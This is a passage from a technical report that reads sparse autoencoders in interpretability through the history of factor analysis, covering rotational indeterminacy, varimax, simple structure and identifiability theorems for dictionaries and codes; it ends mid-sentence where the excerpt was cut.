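# Exploratory and confirmatory methods in interpretability, read through the history of factor analysis

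## The factor model, sparse autoencoders and the terms they share

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many observed variables by a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study mental abilities. Pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, and a factor such as general intelligence is one possible explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can name. Both methods explain observations by unobserved variables, which is difficult because many different sets of such variables can fit the same observations equally well.

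Factor analysts responded by separating two kinds of study. Exploratory analysis looks for factors in the data, while confirmatory analysis tests a structure that the researcher specified before examining the test data. The same distinction applies to interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Interpretability researchers search for features and then have to show that the features are more than products of the search.

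### The factor model

Take a battery of p tests and a large group of people who sit all of them. The factor model treats each person's scores as weighted sums of q factors, with q smaller than p, plus a remainder that belongs to each test alone:

x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of one person's p test scores, measured as deviations from the average. The list f holds that person's factor scores, their values on the q factors. Λ (lambda) is a table, with p rows and q columns, of loadings, the weights of each factor in each test. The remainder ε (epsilon) contains whatever is specific to each test, plus measurement error. Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, explains that the idea behind the equation is that no correlation among the tests remains once the analyst removes the influence of the factors.

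Since nobody observes f, a researcher can judge the model only by what it implies for the variances and covariances of the tests. If the remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, the algebra gives

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Σ (sigma) is the p-by-p table of covariances among the tests, or of correlations when every test has a variance of one. Φ (phi) is the table of correlations among the factors. Ψ (psi) has the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The raised T means that a table's rows and columns are swapped. When the factors are uncorrelated, Φ drops out, and the correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products.

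### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

An example with four tests shows what the second equation leaves undetermined. Vocabulary and reading load 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor and zero on the second. Block puzzles and paper folding load 0.8 and 0.6 on the second factor and zero on the first. The factors are uncorrelated, and the obvious names for them are verbal and spatial ability. The model implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the verbal tests, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between the spatial tests, and zero between any verbal and any spatial test.

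If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees and leave the tests where they are, the new first factor is the sum of the old two, divided by √2. The new second factor is the spatial factor minus the verbal one, also divided by √2.

| Test | Verbal factor | Spatial factor | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0 | 0.495 | −0.495 |
| Block puzzles | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
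| Paper folding | 0 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The correlation between vocabulary and reading is now (0.566 × 0.495) + (−0.566 × −0.495) = 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56, as before. For the spatial pair the sum is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The two products cancel for vocabulary and block puzzles (0.32 − 0.32 = 0) and for the other mixed pairs. The factors also explain the same share of each test's variance under either set of axes (0.64 for vocabulary), so Ψ does not change.

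The new axes change the psychological interpretation: there is now a general factor on which all four tests load positively, and a second factor that contrasts spatial with verbal tests. Someone who saw only the right-hand columns might conclude that the tests reveal a general ability, even though the verbal and spatial tests do not correlate at all. A person one unit above average in verbal ability and average in spatial ability now scores 0.71 on the general factor and −0.71 on the contrast. Both sets of factor scores give the same predicted vocabulary score for this person, 0.8.

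Rotations by angles other than 45 degrees also leave the fit unchanged, because TTᵀ is the identity for any rotation T, and so (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. This is called rotational indeterminacy. A larger sample does not remove it, because more people only make the estimates of 0.56 and 0.48 more precise. If the factors may correlate, even more solutions fit equally well. Jöreskog points out that any invertible linear transformation of the factors changes the loadings, and in general Φ, but leaves Σ unchanged. The usual exploratory procedure therefore starts from mathematically convenient axes, which he calls arbitrary, and then rotates them to more meaningful ones.

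For some purposes none of this matters. The explainer *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* treats the model as a device for predicting a person's answers to some items from answers to others, and every choice of axes gives the same predictions. The trouble begins when someone wants to name a factor or score a person on it. Scoring brings an uncertainty of its own, even after the axes are settled. With uncorrelated factors, the explainer's formula for the best estimate of f is ΛᵀΣ⁻¹x. In the four-test battery the estimated verbal score comes to 0.59 times the vocabulary score plus 0.37 times the reading score, and about 27 per cent of the factor's variance remains undetermined. (A real study would need more tests. With two to a factor, the correlation of 0.56 fixes only the product of the two loadings, so 0.8 and 0.7 are themselves stipulations of the example.)

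### From one factor to confirmatory analysis

The British psychologist Charles Spearman worked with a single common factor. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he reported that among pupils at a preparatory school, classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.63 with musical talent. The correlations decreased in nearly the same order in every row of the table, as expected if every subject draws on one common function to a different degree. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so for any four tests certain products of correlations must be equal. Spearman's figures come fairly close. The correlation of classics with pitch discrimination times that of French with music is 0.38, while the correlation of classics with music times that of French with pitch discrimination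 is 0.41. He concluded that one intellective function lay behind the correlations, but added that this law "must acquire a much vaster corroborative basis" before anyone could accept it even as a general principle.

In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) allowed more than one factor, which made Spearman's model a special case. He objected that a battery usually fits a single factor only because the investigator selected its tests carefully or threw out those that disagreed. When he reanalysed twenty tests that another psychologist had used to support Spearman, he needed two factors, and the tests fell into a verbal group and a perceptual group. He also had 1,300 raters underline which of sixty adjectives they would use to describe someone they knew, and found that five factors accounted for the correlations among the adjectives.

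Thurstone acknowledged that the data could determine how many factors were needed, five in his case, but not what they were. He pictured traits as points on the surface of a ball, with the angle between two points representing their correlation. Moving the axes does not move the points, so the correlations fit any placement of the axes equally well. In 1934 he therefore focused on clusters of tests, because the angles between clusters do not depend on the axes. In the four-test battery, the verbal and spatial pairs are at right angles under both sets of loadings. He later proposed simple structure, a rule for choosing the axes so that each variable loads on few factors and many loadings are near zero. By that rule, the original loadings in the example are preferable to the rotated ones.

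Analysts long looked for simple structure by eye, on plots. In *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, Kaiser (1958) replaced this judgement with varimax, a formula that a computer could maximise, so that two analysts with the same data would get the same axes. His ultimate standard for a rotation method was factorial invariance, meaning that the same factors return when the conditions of the study change, and he ranked simple structure below it.

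Tucker (1955) distinguished exploratory from confirmatory factor studies in *The Objective Definition of Simple Structure in Linear Factor Analysis*, and argued that an objective definition of simple structure depends on the design of the study as well as on the formula. Jöreskog (1969) gave a general method for confirmatory studies in *A General Approach to Confirmatory Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis*. The researcher fixes any number of loadings or other parameters beforehand, estimates the rest, and tests how well the model fits. The right choice of fixed values makes rotation unnecessary.

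Given the four-test battery, an exploratory analyst asks how many factors the correlations require, rotates them, looks at which tests load together and then names the factors. A confirmatory analyst begins with the claim that vocabulary and reading have zero loadings on the spatial factor and that block puzzles and paper folding have zero loadings on the verbal one. Those four zeros rule out the 45-degree rotation, which would replace each of them with a loading of at least 0.4 in absolute value. The claim can also turn out to be wrong, because other people's scores may not fit the zeros. Jöreskog observed in 1978 that most studies are partly exploratory and partly confirmatory, and he advised anyone with a hypothesis from an exploratory analysis to test it on newly collected data.

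Researchers are still developing ways to choose axes. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) proposes an index that weighs the variance a solution explains against the sparseness of its loadings, and uses it to choose among rotations and numbers of factors. How to trade off fit against sparseness is also the central design choice in a sparse autoencoder.

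### Activations and superposition

Factor analysis can be applied to AI without changing the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the factor model to benchmark scores, which take the place of psychological test scores, and treats capabilities as the factors. There are more benchmarks than capabilities, as the classical model requires. An SAE instead uses data from inside the network.

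A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it represents each token by a list of numbers, the activation vector. Each number, or neuron, usually does not stand for one recognisable property of the text, so interpreting the model takes more than going through the neurons one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition may be the cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, though there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles.

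A simple example has three features in a plane, with directions of length one, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is 2d₂ = (−1, 1.732). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the right strengths, 0, 2 and 0. If the first two features are present together, each with strength 1, the same procedure finds the right pair but gives each a strength of only 0.5. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so the strengths cannot be recovered. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at a time.

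The example also has an indeterminacy like the one in factor analysis. Because the three directions sum to zero, the strengths (0, 2, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (2, 4, 2) all produce the same activation, so the data cannot distinguish them. A preference for few and small strengths selects the first.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has to find the directions as well as the strengths. Its encoder turns an activation vector x, with d numbers, into a code z with m numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

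z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights and the b terms are constants, all of which training adjusts. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each of the m units, with its encoder and decoder directions, is a latent, and the columns of W_dec together form the dictionary. A feature is the property of the text that a latent is supposed to represent. (Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every latent represents something.)

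Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant α times the sum of the sizes of the latent activations. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that raising α makes the latent activations sparser and easier to interpret, but loses information and makes the reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each dictionary direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the directions to match. Factor analysts deal with the same freedom of scale by giving every factor a variance of one.

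The L1 penalty pushes all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and used a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable α. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of this kind with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Some latents in large SAEs stop activating altogether during training. In their experiments, this happened to up to 90 per cent of latents without countermeasures, and to 7 per cent in the largest SAE with countermeasures.

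A good reconstruction does not by itself make a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every data point, but it would have no structure worth interpreting. Thurstone had made much the same remark about factors, that one can always account for a table of correlations by postulating as many abilities as there are tests, "and nothing is thereby accomplished." In practice, SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

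Sparsity partly determines which axes to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it breaks much of the rotational symmetry in the decomposition of activations, so that an otherwise arbitrary basis can become a set of candidate features. Thurstone's reason for simple structure was similar, but the zeros are in a different place. Simple structure means a sparse Λ, in which each test depends on few factors, whereas an SAE has a sparse z, in which each token activates few latents, and a dictionary direction may involve every neuron in the layer. A result about one kind of sparsity therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

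Whether the resulting features exist in the network is a separate question. Thurstone thought that when one factor suffices, asking whether there "really" are several is as pointless as asking how many accelerations "really" move a particle. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, but thought that the reappearance of similar features in different models was some evidence for the first view.

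### How latents receive labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered latents without names. In factor analysis, as Jöreskog describes it, the researcher examines the content of the tests that load heavily on a factor, infers a trait they share and names the factor after it. Choosing the name leaves room for judgement. Thurstone reported a study in which his wife gave eleven attitude scales to about 380 students. He recognised the most prominent common factor as radicalism, but conceded that there was some question whether to call it conservatism or religion.

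SAE researchers cannot proceed in quite this way, because the variables that make up a dictionary direction are neurons, which have numbers instead of descriptive names. They look instead at the cases, which are the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and language models now do most of the reading. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model receives ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) supplies the five strongest contexts, the layer, and the ten output tokens that the latent's decoder direction most promotes and the ten it most suppresses. Reading these token lists is the closest equivalent to reading a column of loadings. The labelling model also rates its confidence and may answer "Uninterpretable" if it finds no consistent pattern.

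The strongest examples can mislead. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports that they often resemble one another closely, which draws the labelling model towards their surface wording. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic measure would give the label "stop" a high score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, even though it also covers a great many in which the feature is inactive.

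Much of this work is openly exploratory. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) trains SAEs with 82,944 latents, of which 64 may be active at a time, and searches them for directions linked to habits of writing. It sets no hypotheses beforehand and draws candidate labels from the generated text. Labels can also be tested as predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes a description of a latent from one set of articles, and a second model uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in excerpts from other articles. To make the test harder, some of the excerpts in which the latent is inactive activate another latent with a similar decoder direction. This applies Jöreskog's recommended confirmatory step to the label. It does not test the dictionary, since a latent can have an accurate description and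 still be absent from the next training run.

### Counterparts and mismatches

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes, as practitioners had long suspected. The natural check is to repeat the training from a new seed, the random starting point of a run, and compare the results. The table below pairs this check with the psychologist's new sample of people. Apart from the link between sparsity and rotation, the table's pairings are original to this report.

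| Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of one person, x | Activation vector of one token, x | Tests have a readable content, neurons seldom do |
| Loadings, Λ | Dictionary, W_dec | Simple structure makes loadings sparse; dictionary directions need not be |
| Factor scores, f | Code, z | Factor scores may be negative and are rarely zero; most entries of a code are zero |
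| Remainder, ε | Reconstruction error, x − x̂ | The factor model requires uncorrelated remainders; the SAE loss only makes the error small |
| Rotation to simple structure | L1 penalty or TopK | Rotation follows the fitting and leaves the fit alone; sparsity is part of the fitting and costs accuracy |
| New samples of people | New seeds | A new sample changes the data; a new seed keeps the data and changes the starting point |

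The last row matters for any comparison of replication rates. Factors are tested on a new sample of people. Testing a latent under a new seed is easier because only the randomness in training changes, while the network and often the text stay the same. Failing this easier test is therefore more damaging, and passing it is less impressive.

Two mismatches go deeper than the table shows. The first is that factor analysis uses fewer factors than variables, whereas an SAE normally uses more latents than dimensions. Thurstone went from sixty adjectives to five factors, while Bricken and colleagues went from 512 neurons to as many as 131,072 latents. With few factors and known loadings, a linear formula gives the best estimate of each person's scores. With more latents than dimensions, even a known dictionary allows infinitely many codes for the same activation, as in the example of three directions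 in a plane, and sparsity is needed to choose one. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally hard in general. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in using a simple encoder that does not attempt this, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

The other mismatch favours the study of networks. A researcher can change one latent's entry in the code, pass the altered activation on to the next layer and compare the outputs, whereas a psychologist cannot raise a pupil's verbal factor by one unit, hold everything else fixed and give the test again. Bricken and colleagues stressed that SAE training does not use a latent's effects on the network's output. Those effects can therefore provide evidence about a feature beyond what was used to find it.

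## Mathematical results: when sparsity fixes the axes

Thurstone chose among equally well-fitting solutions by counting zeros in the loadings, while SAE training rewards zeros in the codes. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved that either kind of sparsity can single out one set of axes. Their proofs rest on assumptions about the data, some of them doubtful for language models.

### Thurstone's criteria and the varimax formula

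By 1947 Thurstone had turned simple structure into five criteria, which Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote in full. They apply to a table of loadings with one row for each test and one column for each of k factors:

1. Every row has at least one zero.
2. Every column has zeros in k linearly independent rows.
3. For every pair of columns, several tests have a zero in one column but not in the other.
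4. With four or more factors, a large proportion of tests have zeros in both columns of any pair.
5. Only a few tests have non-zero loadings in both columns of any pair.

(Rohe and Zeng point out that the second criterion is impossible as worded. Rows that share a zero in the same column span at most k − 1 dimensions, so k of them cannot be linearly independent.)

Thurstone wanted the solution to be unique. A rotation that produces many zeros has little scientific value if another rotation produces just as many in different places. He thought his criteria were probably sufficient to rule out a second such rotation, but he had no proof. He relied instead on plots in which each test is a point whose coordinates are its loadings on two factors. When the criteria hold, most points lie at the origin or along two lines through it, which he called radial streaks. If the points fill a circle evenly,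 he warned, the plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He never interpreted a factor without first looking at these plots.

Kaiser's varimax replaces this inspection with a number. If aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j after rotation, and the table has n rows, varimax is the rotation that maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ²)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared entries in column j. It is large when a column has a few large entries and many near zero. In the four-test battery, V is at its maximum of 0.155 for the original axes and is 0.007 after the 45-degree rotation.

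*Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2023), the journal version of the same paper, uses a single point (x, y) at distance one from the origin to explain why the formula gives higher values when coordinates are zero. Since x² + y² = 1, the sum x⁴ + y⁴ equals 1 − 2x²y², which is greatest when x or y is zero. A point therefore adds most to the total when an axis runs through it. With many points, the best axes run through or near as many of them as possible.

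### Round clouds and radial streaks

Statistics textbooks have long treated rotation as an aid to reading the results, not as a way to find anything in the data. They cite Anderson and Rubin's 1956 proof that if the factor scores are normally distributed, the data contain no information about where the axes belong. Rohe and Zeng accept the proof but argue that statisticians drew too broad a conclusion from it. Their argument starts from a theorem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860 in his work on gases. It states that among distributions of independent variables, only the normal distribution looks the same after every rotation.

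Two independent normal scores with variance one have a joint density proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2). The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the scores is a round cloud with no preferred direction.

Now suppose that each factor is zero for 90 per cent of people and equals √10 or −√10, with equal probability, for everyone else. The variances are still one and the factors are still uncorrelated, so an analyst who computes only covariances cannot distinguish this population from the round cloud. A plot shows the difference: of 1,000 people, about 810 are at the origin, 180 are on one of the two axes and only 10 are off both. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the 180 people lie on the diagonals between the new axes.

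Varimax detects the difference because it uses fourth powers. When two independent factors have mean zero and variance one, and the analyst's axes are at an angle θ to the true ones, the average fourth power of the scores on those axes is

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

Here κ is the kurtosis of the true scores (their average fourth power), averaged over the two factors. For normally distributed scores, κ is 3, so the term that contains the angle disappears. In the sparse example, κ is 0.1 × 100 = 10. When all columns have variance one, the second part of V does not change with the angle, so varimax chooses the angle with the highest value in the table.

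| Angle from the true axes | Both factors normal (κ = 3) | Both factors zero for 90% of people (κ = 10) | One factor always +1 or −1, the other normal (average κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 15° | 3 | 9.13 | 2.13 |
| 30° | 3 | 7.38 | 2.38 |
| 45° | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The last column is a counterexample that Kaizheng Wang contributed to the published discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper. The factors are independent and one of them is not normal, so the data contain information about the axes. Varimax still places the axes 45 degrees off, because the kurtosis is too low. Rohe and Zeng exclude such cases by requiring every factor to be leptokurtic, which means that its kurtosis is above 3. They prove that enough sparsity guarantees this. Any variable that is zero with a probability above 5/6, but not always zero, has a kurtosis above 3 if its fourth moment is finite. So when Thurstone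 looked for radial streaks, he was checking the condition that varimax needs, though he didn't know it.

Rohe and Zeng's full procedure starts with principal component analysis, which finds the k-dimensional space that best approximates the data table. With enough data, the components are the true factor scores turned by an unknown rotation. Varimax then finds that rotation, apart from the order and signs of the factors. The main theorem covers tables whose numbers of rows and columns grow together. If the rows are independent draws from one distribution, and the factors are independent of one another, leptokurtic and without very heavy tails, the estimated scores of every row converge to the true ones. When Rohe and Zeng applied the procedure to citations among 22,688 academic journals, the ten factors corresponded to recognisable fields such as medicine, geology, economics and dentistry.

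Convergence can be slow. In Marianna Pensky's noiseless simulations, increasing the number of rows from 100 to 500 reduced the average error from 0.17 to 0.08 when the kurtosis was 9, but only from 0.34 to 0.30 when it was 3.25. Rungang Han and Anru Zhang proved that the number of rows must grow roughly with the square of the number of factors, so 100 factors require on the order of 10,000 rows. A sample of ordinary size may therefore be too small to recover axes that are provably identifiable.

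Another contributor, Mark Pilling, raised a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Statistical packages offer several rotation methods, and analysts often pick the one whose factors make most sense to them. Pilling asked whether, if rotation is a form of statistical inference, this is a kind of p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and keeps the one that fits expectations. The theorem covers a single criterion fixed in advance, so its guarantee does not extend to an analyst who chooses among several after seeing the results.

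### Sparse loadings and sparse codes

The main theorem requires factor scores to be sparse, or at least leptokurtic, across people, whereas Thurstone's criteria require loadings to be sparse across tests. Swapping the rows and columns of the data table turns one problem into the other. With people in rows and tests in columns, and without the remainder, the factor model for the whole table is X = FΛᵀ, where F holds everyone's factor scores. The transposed table is Xᵀ = ΛFᵀ, with the loadings in the position the scores held before. A method that finds sparse scores in the transposed table therefore finds sparse loadings in the original. Rohe and Zeng use this symmetry to extend varimax to estimating the loadings, if the loadings meet the conditions.

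The same step relates the SAE to simple structure, though Rohe and Zeng do not discuss SAEs and this application is original to this report. If each row of X is one token's activation vector, the SAE approximates X by ZDᵀ, where Z holds the codes and D the dictionary. The transposed table is approximately DZᵀ, in which neurons are the cases, tokens are the "tests" and the codes are the loadings. Thurstone's first criterion then requires that every token leave at least one latent inactive, and his fifth that few tokens activate both latents of any pair. An SAE therefore favors simple structure, but in the transposed table rather than the original.

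Researchers have to check for each kind of data whether the loadings or the scores identify the axes. Florian Pargent, David Goretzko and Timo von Oertzen, psychologists who also contributed to the discussion, examined 687 people's answers to 300 personality items and records of smartphone use. They found radial streaks in the loadings but not in people's scores. This is plausible because a questionnaire item usually addresses one or two traits, while hardly anyone has exactly zero extraversion. They also found that filling in missing values and then processing the data badly could create streaks in the scores, on components with no sensible interpretation. Streaks are therefore evidence about the axes only if the data preparation did not produce them.

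The theorem also applies poorly to small batteries of tests. In the four-test battery, only half the loadings are zero, well short of 5/6. Varimax still finds the right axes because each test loads on exactly one factor, a special case that Harris and Kaiser had already solved in 1964. In many psychological models, tests load on more than one factor. Yang Liu gave the example of a battery in which every test loads on a general factor and one specific factor. With fewer than twelve factors, such a battery has too few zero loadings to meet the 5/6 condition.

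Factor analysts now often look for zero loadings while fitting the model instead of rotating afterwards. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* traces this approach to work from around 2010 that added an L1 penalty on the loadings. In a simulation by Yunxiao Chen and Gongjun Xu, a rotation that minimised the L1 norm of the scores was more accurate than varimax when half the true scores were zero, but less accurate when none were zero and their distribution had heavy tails.

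The two methods also differ in the number of latents, and transposing the table does not change that. Varimax rotates a set of perpendicular axes, and a layer with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 of them, so a dictionary with thousands of directions requires a different theorem.

### Uniqueness with more features than dimensions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, begin by assuming what many interpretability researchers believe, that a network's activations are sums of features with fixed directions. For every input x, the activation is

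f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are M unit-length directions, and z(x) lists the strengths of the M features, all non-negative and at most K of them non-zero. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic. They then ask whether a dictionary other than A could produce the same activations just as sparsely.

Part of the answer depends on the geometry of the directions. There must be a number γ (gamma) greater than zero such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The limit is 2K because two codes with K active features each can differ in up to 2K entries. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, A would send their difference to zero, which the condition rules out.

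The previous section's three directions, 120 degrees apart, satisfy the condition only when one feature is active at a time. The condition then applies to pairs of directions and holds with γ = 0.71. When two features may be active, it applies to all three directions together and fails, because equal amounts of the three sum to zero.

The inputs must also be varied enough that, for every possible set of K features, some inputs activate exactly that set, with strengths that do not all fall into a finite number of smaller subspaces. Given both conditions, Theorem 1 applies to any other dictionary that meets the same geometric condition and reproduces the activations exactly. Such a dictionary cannot use fewer than K features per input. If it has the same size and the same K as A, it must be identical to A apart from the order of its directions. If it has fewer directions than A, it needs at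 least 2K features for some inputs.

Peng and colleagues offer an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by using a single word, "sidewalktree", for both. But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would need a second word meaning "without sidewalk", so it would be better to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

This conclusion is stronger than Thurstone could offer for his criteria, but it depends on a very strong assumption. With 4,096 features, 32 of them active at a time, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible sets of active features. No corpus contains them all, and many could never occur. For example, if a network has one feature for the token "the" and another for "of", no token activates both. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve.

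Theorem 2 is closer to practice. It allows a dictionary with m directions, fewer than the true number, and imperfect reconstruction on a particular collection of texts. The assumption about combinations is weaker too. For any two features i and j, there must be at least a fixed probability ρ that j is inactive when i is active. The strengths of the active features must also vary over their whole range. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that activate feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the m most common. If the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, the dictionary contains a close match for every feature with

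pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. Common features are thus recovered first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

The number of features guaranteed to be recovered can be small. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundred times rarer than the first. The number of guaranteed features then grows only with the square root of m. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions, that is 128 multiplied by a constant of unknown size. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations and regard the bound as loose. The guarantee also depends on two conditions that researchers cannot check: the SAE must use the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real network, and training must come close to the best possible dictionary. The theorem does yield predictions that could fail, and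 Peng and colleagues tested them by comparing SAEs that differed in size and training data.

### When the dictionary is settled but the codes are not

Nelson and colleagues use a weaker standard than Peng and colleagues, one that does not assume a network has true features. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. Such agreement does not show that the features are real, but if the runs disagree, at least one of the results must be wrong.

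The classical condition for unique codes, the restricted isometry property, comes from signal processing. A dictionary D has this property if, for some small number δ (delta) and every code z with at most k active latents,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Decoding must nearly preserve the length of every sparse code. For just two directions, the smallest possible δ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are perpendicular and close to one when they are nearly parallel.

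Nearly parallel directions make codes hard to tell apart, because different codes produce almost the same activation. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, the codes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) produce activations whose squared distance is only 0.05. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mean squared reconstruction error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations scaled to length one, which is too large to distinguish the two codes.

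Codes can also be ambiguous when reconstruction is perfect. Take the dictionary d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.707, 0.707) and d₄ = (0.707, −0.707), with two latents active at a time. The activation (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 1.414d₃. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation without error. Two training runs could therefore learn the same four directions but use different latents for the same activation.

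Nelson and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that this can happen on a larger scale. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a set of inputs with positive probability. They found a similar pattern when they matched the latents of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40 per cent.

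Checking the isometry condition for every combination of k latents is not feasible, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur, meaning the latents active in either of two random inputs. They also assume that the codes are varied enough. Each latent must sometimes be the only one that two random inputs share. For any two latents, there must also sometimes be two inputs, one containing each latent, that share no active latents, which excludes pairs that always occur together. Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.6 bounds how far two SAEs can differ in both dictionary and codes. The bound shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, provided that δ stays fixed.

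Factor analysts know a similar problem as factor-score indeterminacy. Louis Guttman, in *The Determinacy of Factor Score Matrices* (1955), worked out how bad it can be. Let ρ² now stand for the share of a factor's variance that the tests can predict. A person's factor score is the sum of a predicted part, with variance ρ², and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ² that is uncorrelated with every test. Now reverse the sign of everyone's remainder. The new scores have the same variance and the same correlation with every test, so the data support them equally well. Their correlation with the old scores is

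ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

If the tests predict 80 per cent of a factor's variance, the correlation between two equally valid sets of scores can be as low as 0.6. Someone with a predicted score of 0.3 and a remainder of 0.45 scores 0.75 in one set, where the remainder is added, and −0.15 in the other, where it is subtracted. The first score is well above average and the second slightly below. If the tests predict only 50 per cent, the correlation can be zero. For the verbal factor in the four-test battery, 27 per cent of the variance is undetermined and the correlation can be as low as 0.47. All these figures assume that the loadings are known exactly.

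In both Guttman's result and Nelson and colleagues' theorem, the table of loadings or directions can be perfectly stable while the values for individual cases are not. This comparison is original to this report. The causes and remedies differ. Guttman's indeterminacy comes from the part of each test that the factors do not explain, and longer batteries reduce it. With ten tests that each load 0.7 on a factor, ρ² rises to 0.91 and the lowest possible correlation to 0.81. A researcher cannot add neurons to a layer in the same way, and adding latents gives the codes more ways to differ. Disagreement about codes matters even when the dictionary replicates well, because a monitor that looks for a latent in a particular conversation uses the code.

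### Features that co-occur, form hierarchies or lie on a curve

Both papers exclude pairs of features that always appear together. If features 1 and 2 always have the same strength z, they contribute z(a₁ + a₂) to the activation. Any two directions with the same sum fit equally well, and a single latent along the sum can replace both. Thurstone's third criterion guards against the same problem by requiring tests that load on one factor of a pair but not on the other. In real text, many properties almost always appear together. A small ρ is enough for the theorems in principle, but the evidence for separating two such features comes from the few texts in which only one is present.

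Hierarchies break the assumption in one direction only. Every text about jazz is about music, though not the reverse. Peng and colleagues show that an SAE may then find the right occasions for both features but not the right directions. If feature j is active only when feature i is, then for any λ ≥ 0

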